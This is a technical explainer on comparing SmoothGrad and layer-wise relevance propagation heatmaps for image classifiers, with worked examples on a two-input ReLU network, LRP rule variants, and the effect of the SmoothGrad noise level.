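# Comparing SmoothGrad and LRP heatmaps: how to check agreement, what it shows about faithfulness, and what averaging gradients costs

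## What a SmoothGrad map and an LRP map are

SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining a single decision of a neural network that classifies images. Each takes a trained network, an image and one of the network's classes, and returns a number for every pixel, meant to measure how much that pixel mattered to the network's output for that class. This grid of numbers is called an attribution map, and a heatmap is the same map drawn in colour. The heatmap for a photograph of a rooster, for example, might be a dark square with a red patch where the comb is. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, and *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced SmoothGrad.

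SmoothGrad and LRP heatmaps of the same image often highlight only roughly the same features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, observe that two methods applied to one prediction tend to match on the broad features but can rank them very differently. Agreement is how similar two attribution maps of the same image, network and class score are, under a stated measure. Faithfulness is how well one map reflects what the network used to reach its output, so two maps can agree closely and both be unfaithful.

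The class score, or logit, is the network's output for one class before the last step, the softmax, turns the outputs into probabilities. A classifier with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 class scores for each image and picks the class with the highest. Both maps have to explain the same score. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues normally start LRP from the score of the predicted class, but note that a user may prefer the score of the true class when the network has made a mistake. This is sensible if the SmoothGrad map uses the true class too. Otherwise the heatmaps explain different scores, and we can't learn anything about the methods from a mismatch between them.

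### The gradient map and SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad starts from the gradient map, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, taken at the image itself. With $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, the gradient map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly and all the others stay where they are. (A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, which the user has to combine before drawing the map.)

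A network with two inputs is small enough to do by hand. Take $x = (2, 1)$ and treat the two numbers as two pixels. The network has two hidden neurons and no bias terms, that is, no constants added inside the neurons. Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 = 4.$$

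The output $y$ represents the class score. Both hidden neurons are active, so near this input $y = (x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1$. Raising $x_1$ by a small amount raises $y$ by twice that amount. Raising $x_2$ lowers $h_1$ as much as it raises $h_2$, which leaves $y$ unchanged. So the gradient map is $(2, 0)$.

Many published heatmaps instead show gradient × input, which is the gradient map multiplied pixel by pixel by the image. Here that gives $(2 \times 2,\ 0 \times 1) = (4, 0)$. The reason for multiplying is clearest in a linear model, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, where the gradient for feature $i$ is the weight $w_i$ for every image, while $w_i x_i$ is the amount the feature adds to the sum for this particular image. But Smilkov and colleagues note that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up in the product, so if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background won't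 appear in the map even if the model classifies it correctly.

On a large network the gradient map usually looks like static, with bright pixels scattered over regions that seem irrelevant to the class. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate with changes to the image that are too small to matter. To illustrate this, they added noise too faint for a person to notice to an image, then moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy version, recording the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives changed a great deal. If that is typical, the gradient at any one image partly reflects these small fluctuations, and an average over nearby images should be more informative. They offered this as a conjecture and left open the possibility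 that averaging helps for some other reason.

Computing the average exactly is out of reach in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values. SmoothGrad estimates it by sampling:

1. Copy the image and add to each pixel value its own random draw of Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient map of the class score at this noisy copy.
3. Do the same with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradient maps.
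4. Average the maps, pixel by pixel.

As a formula:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The user chooses the noise level σ, often stated as a share of the range of pixel values, and the sample count $n$. SmoothGrad computes the gradient at each noisy image and then averages the gradients. Averaging the images first would roughly restore the original image and yield its ordinary gradient map. Any visual smoothness is a by-product of averaging gradients across nearby images. Despite its name, SmoothGrad does not blur the heatmap by mixing each pixel with the pixels beside it.

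Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write SmoothGrad as the expected gradient under the noise. Averaging the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image estimates that expectation, so a second run with new noise gives a slightly different map. The map is still a gradient, measured in score per unit of pixel value. Some users then multiply it by the image (Smilkov and colleagues show both versions), so readers of a comparison have to check which version it used.

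### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP begins with the class score itself and divides it up. The review by Samek and colleagues compares the procedure to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits: whatever relevance flows into a neuron from above flows out to the neurons below. The steps are these:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Give the output neuron of the chosen class a relevance equal to its class score.
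3. Split the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed into it, using a formula called an LRP rule. Add up what each lower neuron receives from all the neurons above it.
4. Repeat, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

The relevance that arrives at the pixels is the LRP map. If no layer loses or adds any, the total stays the same all the way down:

$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_{\text{pixels}} R_p .$$

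This property, called conservation, puts the LRP map in the units of the class score, and each pixel's value is a signed share of that score. Bach and colleagues read a positive value as evidence for the class and a negative value as evidence against it.

Conservation alone does not determine the map. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The relevances sum to the score, but every input gets the same sign as the prediction, even inputs that count against it. In the small network above, $h_1$ receives 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. If $h_1$ has relevance 1, this rule would give $x_2$ a relevance of $1/3$, although $x_2$ lowered the neuron's value.

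The basic rule, LRP-0, keeps the signs. Let $a_j$ be the activation of a lower neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to a neuron $k$ above it. The product $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is what $j$ contributed to $k$ during the forward pass, and $j$ gets back a share in proportion:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k .$$

On the small network the calculation runs as follows.

- **Output to hidden layer.** The output has relevance 4. Of this, $h_1$ contributed 1 and $h_2$ contributed 3, so $R_{h_1} = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 = 1$ and $R_{h_2} = \tfrac{3}{4} \times 4 = 3$.
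- **From $h_1$ to the inputs.** The contributions are $2 \times 1 = 2$ from $x_1$ and $1 \times (-1) = -1$ from $x_2$, which add up to 1. So $x_1$ receives $\tfrac{2}{1} \times 1 = 2$ and $x_2$ receives $\tfrac{-1}{1} \times 1 = -1$.
- **From $h_2$ to the inputs.** The contributions are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. So $x_1$ receives $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = 2$ and $x_2$ receives $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$.
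- **Sum.** $R_{x_1} = 2 + 2 = 4$ and $R_{x_2} = -1 + 1 = 0$.

The LRP-0 map is $(4, 0)$, which sums to 4, the class score. It equals gradient × input, as it must on any ReLU network without biases. The ReLU step needs no rule of its own because relevance passes through it unchanged. The value for $x_2$ is zero because its one negative and one positive contribution to the output cancel, and the map shows only their sum.

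### The other LRP rules

When the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, LRP-0 divides by a number close to zero, and the shares of relevance can become very large. The other common rules divide a neuron's relevance differently. In the table, $z_k$ is the sum of all contributions to neuron $k$, $z_{jk}^+$ and $z_{jk}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a single contribution, and $z_k^+$ and $z_k^-$ are the sums of those parts over all contributions. The last column applies each rule to $h_1$, which has relevance 1 to pass down and contributions of 2 and −1.

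| Rule | Share of $R_k$ that goes to $j$ | What it changes | Relevance from $h_1$ to ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $z_{jk} / z_k$ | Nothing: shares follow the contributions | (2, −1) |
| LRP-ε | $z_{jk} / (z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k))$ | Shrinks the shares, most of all where contributions cancel | (1, −0.5) for ε = 1 |
| LRP-γ | $(z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+) / (z_k + \gamma z_k^+)$ | Favours positive contributions | (1.33, −0.33) for γ = 1 |
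| LRP-β | $(1+\beta)\, z_{jk}^+ / z_k^+ - \beta\, z_{jk}^- / z_k^-$ | Splits positive and negative contributions separately and fixes their weights | (1, 0) for β = 0; (2, −1) for β = 1 |

LRP-ε does not conserve relevance exactly. In the example, $h_1$ passes on only half of its relevance because ε = 1 is as large as the neuron's whole input. In ordinary use ε is small, and the loss is noticeable mainly at neurons with a weak net input. Biases also change the total. A neuron with a bias $b_k$ gets part of its activation from a constant that belongs to no pixel. Bach and colleagues find that under LRP-0 the fraction $b_k / z_k$ of the neuron's relevance stays with that constant, where $z_k$ now includes the bias. The pixel relevances may therefore not sum to the class score even when the implementation is correct.

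Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) show in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the shares in LRP-γ and LRP-β add up to one at each neuron, and that LRP-γ approaches LRP-β with β = 0 as γ grows without limit. With β = 0, negative contributions get no share and the map has no negative values. Raising β gives negative contributions a share. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, say that β controls how much inhibition enters the map, and report sharper heatmaps at β = 1. The LRP-β formula assumes that a neuron has contributions of both signs. $h_2$ has no negative ones, so for any β above 0 the formula's second term is 0/0, and the software has to handle this case by convention.

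Two differences in notation can trip up a reader who compares papers. Many authors write LRP-β with two parameters, as LRP-αβ. *EVO-LRP*, *EVO-LRP* (2025)

One version of the LRP-αβ rule subtracts the negative term and requires α − β = 1, so β = 1 goes with α = 2. Bach and colleagues add the two terms and require α + β = 1, so the same rule has α = 2 and β = −1. LRP-γ also has two versions, one that boosts positive contributions, as in the table, and one that boosts positive weights. They give the same result wherever the activations are zero or positive, as in every layer fed by a ReLU. They can differ at the first layer, because pixel values are often negative after normalisation.

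An LRP map of a real classifier seldom comes from a single rule. Samek and colleagues, in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, advise using LRP-0 only for simple functions such as the top layers, because in deep networks it picks up the gradient's noise. For their rooster image, they use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional layers below. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several activations, assign all their relevance to that activation. Labeling a heatmap "LRP" therefore leaves most of the method unspecified, and a comparison with SmoothGrad can be repeated only if it lists the LRP rule for each layer and the σ and $n$ used for SmoothGrad.

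## Why the two maps should agree in part and differ in part

On the two-input network, the LRP-0 map and gradient × input were both (4, 0). They must match on any ReLU network. Because SmoothGrad averages the same gradient, this match is the main reason to expect LRP and SmoothGrad heatmaps to resemble each other. But most LRP maps in use apply a rule other than LRP-0 in at least some layers, and SmoothGrad's average differs from the gradient at the original image. A little algebra shows the size and direction of each difference.

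### The equality between LRP-0 and gradient × input

The argument comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*. Take three layers, with neuron $i$ feeding neuron $j$ and neuron $j$ feeding neuron $k$. For an active ReLU, the sum of contributions that LRP-0 divides by is simply the neuron's activation. So the relevance that travels from $k$ down to $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\, R_k = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk}\, \frac{R_k}{a_k},$$

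where the sum runs over the active neurons $j$. The activation $a_j$ appears once above the line and once below, and cancels. The same thing happens at every hidden layer. At the top, LRP sets the relevance of the output neuron equal to its own value, so $R_k / a_k = 1$. What remains is the input times the weights multiplied along each active path and added up over the paths, which by the chain rule is the input times the gradient.

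The two calculations still match when some neurons are inactive, because an inactive ReLU contributes nothing to the output and so receives no relevance, and no gradient passes through it. At a max-pooling layer, both calculations send everything to the largest activation. In the two-input network, $x_1$ has two active paths to the output, each with a weight product of 1, while $x_2$ has one path with a product of −1 and one with a product of 1. Summing the products for each input gives the gradient (2, 0), and multiplying it elementwise by the input (2, 1) gives (4, 0).

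The cancellation also bears on a common complaint about LRP-0. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with an uneven grey background and found that LRP-0 highlighted unhelpful pixels, which they attribute to division by small numbers. When contributions nearly sum to zero, each one's share of the relevance does become very large, but the relevance being divided is small by the same factor. This holds only if the denominator includes the bias, which their printed formula omits. With the bias included, any noise in an LRP-0 map comes from the gradient.

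If $h_1$ in the example has a bias of 1, then $h_1 = 2$ and the class score is 5. The gradient does not change, so gradient × input is still (4, 0). If the LRP denominator includes the bias, $h_1$ passes 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, and 1 stays with the bias. The LRP map is then also (4, 0), but it sums to 4 instead of the class score of 5. If the software leaves the bias out of the denominator, $h_1$ passes down 4 and −2, and the map becomes (6, −1), which sums to 5 but no longer equals gradient × input. A user whose network has biases generally has to choose between a map that equals gradient × input and one that sums exactly to the class score.

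The other condition concerns the activation function. Shrikumar and colleagues require it to be piecewise linear, which is not quite sufficient. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that, when ε is small enough to neglect, LRP-ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope $f'(z)$ of each activation function $f$. The ratio equals the slope for ReLU, but not for a piecewise-linear function that stays at 1 for all $z > 1$, where the slope is 0 and the ratio is $1/z$.

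For smooth activations the gap can be large:

- **Tanh** at $z = 2$ has a slope of 0.07 and a ratio of 0.48.
- **GELU**, common in vision transformers, has a slope of 1.08 and a ratio of 0.84 at $z = 1$.
- **The sigmoid** at $z = 0.01$ has a slope of 0.25 and a ratio of about 50.

Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to give meaningful maps on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and they suspect this blow-up near zero is the cause. Binder and colleagues say that passing relevance unchanged through GELU works in practice, but the resulting map isn't gradient × input.

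### How much ε matters

People often treat LRP-ε as LRP-0 with a small added term that prevents division by near-zero values. *ECQx* (2021), a paper on compressing networks, describes LRP-ε as similar to gradient × input when it is applied to a whole ReLU network.

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) shows that LRP-ε is exactly the product of the input and a modified gradient, in which each active ReLU has slope $z/(z+\varepsilon)$ instead of 1. The smaller slope mainly weakens the contribution of neurons that are barely active.

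Their experiments suggest that even a small ε can matter in a deep network. They trained classifiers with an added penalty for relevance that falls on the background. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, with a 50-layer network, the LRP-ε penalty gave an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is guessing) in a comparable version of the method. The gradient × input penalty gave 0.55 because training did not converge properly. On handwritten digits, with an 18-layer network, the accuracies were 0.97 for LRP-ε and 0.95 for gradient × input. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how easily a network can be trained with each penalty, not how well the two maps correlate. Still, it's a reason not to assume that LRP-ε and gradient × input are interchangeable on a large model.

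The LRP-0 map of a ReLU network equals gradient × input, so it can be computed directly from the gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that this involves no fractions and so needs no ε to stabilise them. The equality also provides a quick test of LRP software. With every layer set to LRP-0, the software's map should match gradient × input for the same class score, up to rounding error. If it doesn't, the treatment of biases is a good place to look.

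### LRP-γ as a smoothed gradient

SmoothGrad and LRP-γ both try to deal with the fluctuating gradients that Smilkov and colleagues observed.

To see how LRP-γ smooths, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. Putting this into the LRP-γ rule and dividing both sides by $a_j$ gives

$$c_j = \sum_k \left(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+\right)\, \frac{a_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\left(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+\right)}\; c_k ,$$

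where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 0 and no bias, the fraction is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The formula is then the ordinary chain rule, and $c$ is the gradient.

A positive γ multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ and makes the fraction vary continuously instead of switching between 0 and 1. For an active neuron the fraction is $z_k / (z_k + \gamma z_k^+)$. It equals $1/(1+\gamma)$ when the neuron has no negative contributions, which exactly offsets the increase in the positive weights, and it falls towards 0 as the negative contributions approach the positive ones in size. A neuron close to its threshold therefore fades out gradually, whereas the plain gradient would drop it all at once. Samek and colleagues compare this to SmoothGrad, with the smoothing built into the network's layers so that a single backward pass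 is enough. They add that the modified gradient is biased towards positive values, as in some older methods such as Guided Backprop.

On the two-input network with γ = 1, the fraction for $h_1$ is $1/(1+2) = 1/3$, so its positive weight counts as $2 \times 1/3 = 0.67$ and its negative weight as −0.33. For $h_2$ the fraction is $1/2$, and each weight counts as 1. Adding the weights for each input gives factors of 1.67 and 0.67, and multiplying these by the inputs gives a map of (3.33, 0.67).

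SmoothGrad reaches its answer by actually moving the input. As the sample count grows, its average approaches the gradient convolved with the Gaussian noise, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) spells out, and for a network this small we can calculate the limit without drawing any samples. With σ = 1, the noisy value of $x_1 - x_2$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so $h_1$ is active in 76.0% of copies. The same calculation for $x_1 + x_2$, which has mean 3, makes $h_2$ active in 98.3%. The SmoothGrad map is

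$$0.760 \times (1, -1) + 0.983 \times (1, 1) = (1.74,\ 0.22),$$

and SmoothGrad × input is (3.49, 0.22).

| Method | Effective weights of $h_1$ | Effective weights of $h_2$ | Map, after multiplying by the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | (4, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.76, −0.76 | 0.98, 0.98 | (3.49, 0.22) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 | (2.50, 0.25) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.67, −0.33 | 1, 1 | (3.33, 0.67) |

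All three modified methods give some credit to $x_2$, which had none before, by weakening $h_1$, the neuron nearer its threshold and the only one in which $x_2$ counts against the class. SmoothGrad weakens both of $h_1$'s weights equally, because each noisy copy of the input turns the whole neuron on or off. LRP-γ reduces the negative weight much more than the positive one, so $x_2$ ends up with three times as much credit. In this respect LRP-ε is more similar to SmoothGrad than LRP-γ is, although Samek and colleagues compare SmoothGrad with LRP-γ.

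Tuning γ doesn't turn one map into the other. A γ of about 0.14 would give $x_2$ the same 0.22, but $x_1$ would then get 3.78 instead of 3.49. The noise level σ determines how far from the image SmoothGrad samples gradients, whereas LRP-γ only uses activations at the image itself. The maps are sure to agree only in the trivial case where σ and γ both go to 0. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) includes a proof that SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as σ goes to 0, so SmoothGrad × input approaches gradient × input, and LRP-γ approaches the same product as γ goes to 0.

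Two calculations that are easy to confuse in code give different results. Averaging the gradients and then multiplying by the clean image gives (3.49, 0.22), while multiplying each gradient by its own noisy image and then averaging gives (3.74, 0.47). On this network, the second calculation is the same as averaging LRP-0 maps over noisy copies of the image, a form of what Binder and colleagues call SmoothLRP.

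### Sensitivity and contribution

A plain SmoothGrad map differs from an LRP map in a more basic way, because SmoothGrad measures sensitivity and LRP measures contribution. Ancona and colleagues explain the distinction with two investments whose total value in ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would add more in the second investment. If someone puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, however, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final capital and the second contributes \$10,000. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. SmoothGrad's averaging over noise doesn't change its ranking, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

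The same reversal happens on the two-input network if we swap the inputs, so that $x = (1, 2)$. Now $h_1$ is off, $h_2$ is 3 and the class score is 3. The LRP-0 map is (1, 2), which puts $x_2$ first. The SmoothGrad map with σ = 1 is (1.22, 0.74), which puts $x_1$ first, though neither map is wrong.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested the distinction on a ReLU network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables. They used the system's equations to work out separate reference answers for sensitivity and attribution. They put the plain gradient in one family and both gradient × input and LRP in another, and conclude that the families measure different things rather than approximating a single true explanation. The families differed most clearly in the sign of their scores. Results from a three-variable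 system don't establish how big the gap is for photographs, but the signs can differ there for the same reason. Many pipelines subtract an average from the pixel values, which makes dark pixels negative. For such a pixel, a positive gradient means a negative contribution, so the two maps can have opposite signs without contradicting each other.

Multiplying SmoothGrad by the input puts it on the side of contribution. It also brings back the blind spot for pixels with the value 0, which all the LRP rules compared here share. The two maps agree perfectly at such a pixel, but the agreement is automatic. Which pixels this affects depends on the preprocessing: they might be black, or they might have the average colour of the training set. (Some LRP users apply a special rule in the first layer, LRP-z<sup>B</sup>, which takes the allowed range of pixel values into account and can give these pixels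 relevance.)

Multiplying by the input image can also make the maps look alike elsewhere, because if both maps contain the image as a factor, some of their resemblance comes from the image itself. Ancona and colleagues note that this multiplication often sharpens a map, and that nobody knows how much of the sharpness comes from the original image.

### Inactive neurons, totals and negative evidence

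Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which gradients miss the inputs' effect on the output. A network has two inputs, both −1, and an output of 0.1. If both inputs were 0, a hidden ReLU would switch on and the output would be 0.5. Changing the inputs from 0 to −1 therefore lowers the output by 0.4, but the gradient at −1 is zero because the ReLU is off. LRP also gives both inputs zero because the inactive neuron passes no relevance back to them. SmoothGrad can give the inputs nonzero scores if the noise is strong enough to switch the neuron on in some of the noisy copies.

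This produces disagreement that no choice of γ can remove. At the swapped input (1, 2), LRP-γ gives (1, 2) for every γ, because $h_1$ is off and $h_2$ has only positive contributions. With σ = 1, $h_1$ is on in 24% of the noisy copies, and SmoothGrad × input gives (1.22, 1.49).

The totals also differ. At the original input, the LRP-γ map sums to the class score of 4, while SmoothGrad × input sums to 3.71. SmoothGrad's values don't have to add up to the score. Their size also depends on the weights in a way that the size of LRP's shares need not. Binder and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gradient that grows with the size of the weights, and one for the LRP-β shares that doesn't involve the weights. A difference in raw magnitude between the two maps is therefore a poor guide to whether they highlight the same pixels.

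LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive evidence and SmoothGrad does not, which makes the maps differ in a more systematic way. On the two-input network, raising γ from 0 moves the LRP-γ map from (4, 0) towards (3, 1), the map for LRP-β with β = 0. Where SmoothGrad × input is negative, we should expect LRP-γ to be less negative, or even positive.

Setting β = 1 brings the negative evidence back, which is why *ECQx* uses it in convolutional layers. But every neuron with contributions of both signs then passes on a positive total of 2 and a negative total of −1 per unit of relevance, however strong the negative contributions were. The contributions in $h_1$ happen to be exactly 2 and −1, which there is no reason to expect in a real network. The map here is therefore (4, 0) again, provided that $h_2$, which has no negative contributions, passes its relevance on in the usual proportions.

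The table below shows what this implies for a ReLU network. The levels of agreement are inferences from the algebra and assume that every layer uses the same LRP rule. For LRP-0, they also assume that the denominators include the biases. In practice, LRP maps usually mix rules, and a map should be closer to gradient × input when more of its layers use LRP-0.

| LRP rule | Expected agreement with SmoothGrad | Expected agreement with SmoothGrad × input |
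|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Low: sensitivity against contribution, with opposite signs wherever pixel values are negative | Exact as σ goes to 0; lower once averaging removes noise that LRP-0 keeps |
| LRP-ε | Low, for the same reason | Like LRP-0 when ε is tiny; possibly higher at a moderate ε, since both weaken neurons near their threshold |
| LRP-γ | Low to moderate, mostly on strong positive regions | Moderate: similar positive regions, weaker match on negative ones |
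| LRP-β, β = 0 | Low to moderate, with no negative values to match | Moderate on positive regions, none on negative ones |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | Low: signs still depend on the pixel values | Moderate: signs can match, but the sizes of negative values need not |

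## Choosing the noise level

The worked examples so far used σ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, but the choice needs more care on a real network. A small σ leaves the SmoothGrad map close to the speckled gradient map, while a large σ gives a softer map that reflects how the network behaves on very noisy images. An LRP map may resemble one of these much more than the other, so if the methods are compared at a single σ, that choice partly determines how well they appear to agree.

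### Why gradient maps are noisy

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same neurons are active and jumps when a neuron switches on or off. In the two-input network, $h_1$ switches at $x_1 = x_2$. At (1.01, 1) the class score is 2.02 and the gradient is (2, 0). At (0.99, 1) the score is 1.99 and the gradient is (1, 1). The score barely changes, but the gradient for $x_2$ rises from zero to match the gradient for $x_1$. A large network has many neurons that can switch, so even a tiny change to an image can cause many such jumps. Researchers call this gradient shattering, and *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) presents SmoothGrad as a remedy for it.

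Smilkov and colleagues observed these jumps along a path between two images that look identical and differ by noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. They plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient map to check that the jumps were large relative to the whole map. The plot covers one pixel of one image, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

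A large derivative can come from a ripple that hardly affects the score. Suppose the score is $0.02\sin(100a) + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two pixels with values between 0 and 1. At $a = 0$ the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks $a$ first. But changing $a$ can move the score by at most 0.04, while changing $b$ can move it by 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the derivative for $a$ by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$, so at σ = 0.02 the SmoothGrad map is (0.27, 1) and $b$ ranks first.

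Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise level by eye. They ran Inception v3, an image classifier, on five ImageNet photographs of gazelles and averaged the gradients from 50 noisy copies of each photograph at several noise levels. Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range seemed to best balance the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the image. They noted that the ideal level depends on the input. A level of 10–20% is a sensible place to start, but these results are weak evidence that it suits any other network.

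The recommended noise level also goes well beyond the demonstration. The demonstration supports averaging over images that look the same, but on the usual scale of 0 to 255, noise at 10% has a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels, which is easily visible.

### What the noise level selects

Let $\tilde S_\sigma(x)$ be the average class score over noisy copies of the image $x$. It is the original class score blurred with Gaussian noise:

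$$\tilde S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right], \qquad \nabla \tilde S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

The second equation holds because, under mild conditions, differentiating before or after averaging gives the same result. SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so, as Sarpong and Commey point out, the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) derive the same result in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* and show that the shape and width of the noise determine what the average converges to, so the choice of σ determines which function the user is explaining.

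The blurred score and its gradient have exact values for the two-input network at (2, 1). The last column shows the result when the software takes absolute values before averaging.

| σ | Blurred class score | Average gradient | Average absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 0.5 | 4.03 | (1.92, 0.08) | (1.92, 0.08) |
| 1 | 4.21 | (1.74, 0.22) | (1.74, 0.25) |
| 3 | 5.84 | (1.35, 0.17) | (1.35, 0.45) |

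As the noise increases, the entry for $x_2$ rises to about 0.24 near σ = 1.35, then falls back towards 0. The blurred score rises from 4 to 5.84 at σ = 3, so the map at that noise level explains a function whose value at this input is nearly 50% higher than the network's.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) fit a linear model by least squares to the class scores of many noisy copies of an image. They prove that with enough copies, the model's slopes equal the SmoothGrad map. At σ = 1, the best linear model of the two-input network near (2, 1) therefore has slopes of 1.74 and 0.22. The SmoothGrad map describes the network's overall trend across images with that much noise, and changing σ changes which images are included.

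Taking absolute values before averaging breaks this link. In the table, $x_2$ has a derivative of +1 in some noisy copies and −1 in others. These cancel in the signed average but add up in the absolute average, which is why the latter reaches 0.45 at σ = 3. Sarpong and Commey note that the absolute version isn't the gradient of any smoothed model, although their survey defines SmoothGrad with absolute values.

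Dropping the sign after averaging is safer than dropping it before, because the map still shows the size of the blurred function's gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found that ImageNet maps looked clearer without signs. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign, though the network recognises a ball in both. On handwritten digits, which are always white, they found the sign informative. Since the LRP map has signs too, anyone comparing the two maps should average the gradients with their signs and report whether they then drop the signs from both maps.

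### What smoothing removes

Smilkov and colleagues considered the possibility that the speckle is real and scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats this question as unsettled. Those who favour smoothing think most of the speckle consists of ripples like the one above. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) interprets the results of SmoothGrad and related methods as suggesting that local averages may show meaningful directions more clearly than the gradient at one point does.

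Smoothing also makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, the expected SmoothGrad maps of two images differ by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between the images. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit. But stability can't settle the dispute, because a map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable and explain none of them.

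The case against smoothing is that it explains a smoother surrogate function instead of the network itself. To find the source of the speckle, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained small convolutional networks with the same architecture but different activation functions, either ReLU or softplus, a version of ReLU with a rounded corner. On every dataset they tried, the rounder activations gave smoother gradient maps without any averaging. The speckle therefore comes at least partly from sharp bends in the function the network computes.

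The rounder activations also lowered accuracy on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, even after long training. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the drop to the activations preventing the network from learning fine detail. Part of the drop may instead occur because networks with ReLU are easier to train, since good starting weights for them are well established.

Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and of its surrogate, summed over the data. For the two-input network at (2, 1) alone, the gap is 0.01 at σ = 0.5, 0.12 at σ = 1 and 0.45 at σ = 3. Many explanation methods have no stated surrogate, so they use a substitute measure. They convert each map to pixel ranks and calculate the average spatial frequency of the ranked map, which is higher for more speckled maps. They then record how much this average differs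 from that of the plain gradient map. The table gives these frequencies, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000, with the change from the gradient map in brackets.

| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.394 (0.005) |
| Same architecture, softplus | 0.202 | 0.196 (0.005) | Undefined |
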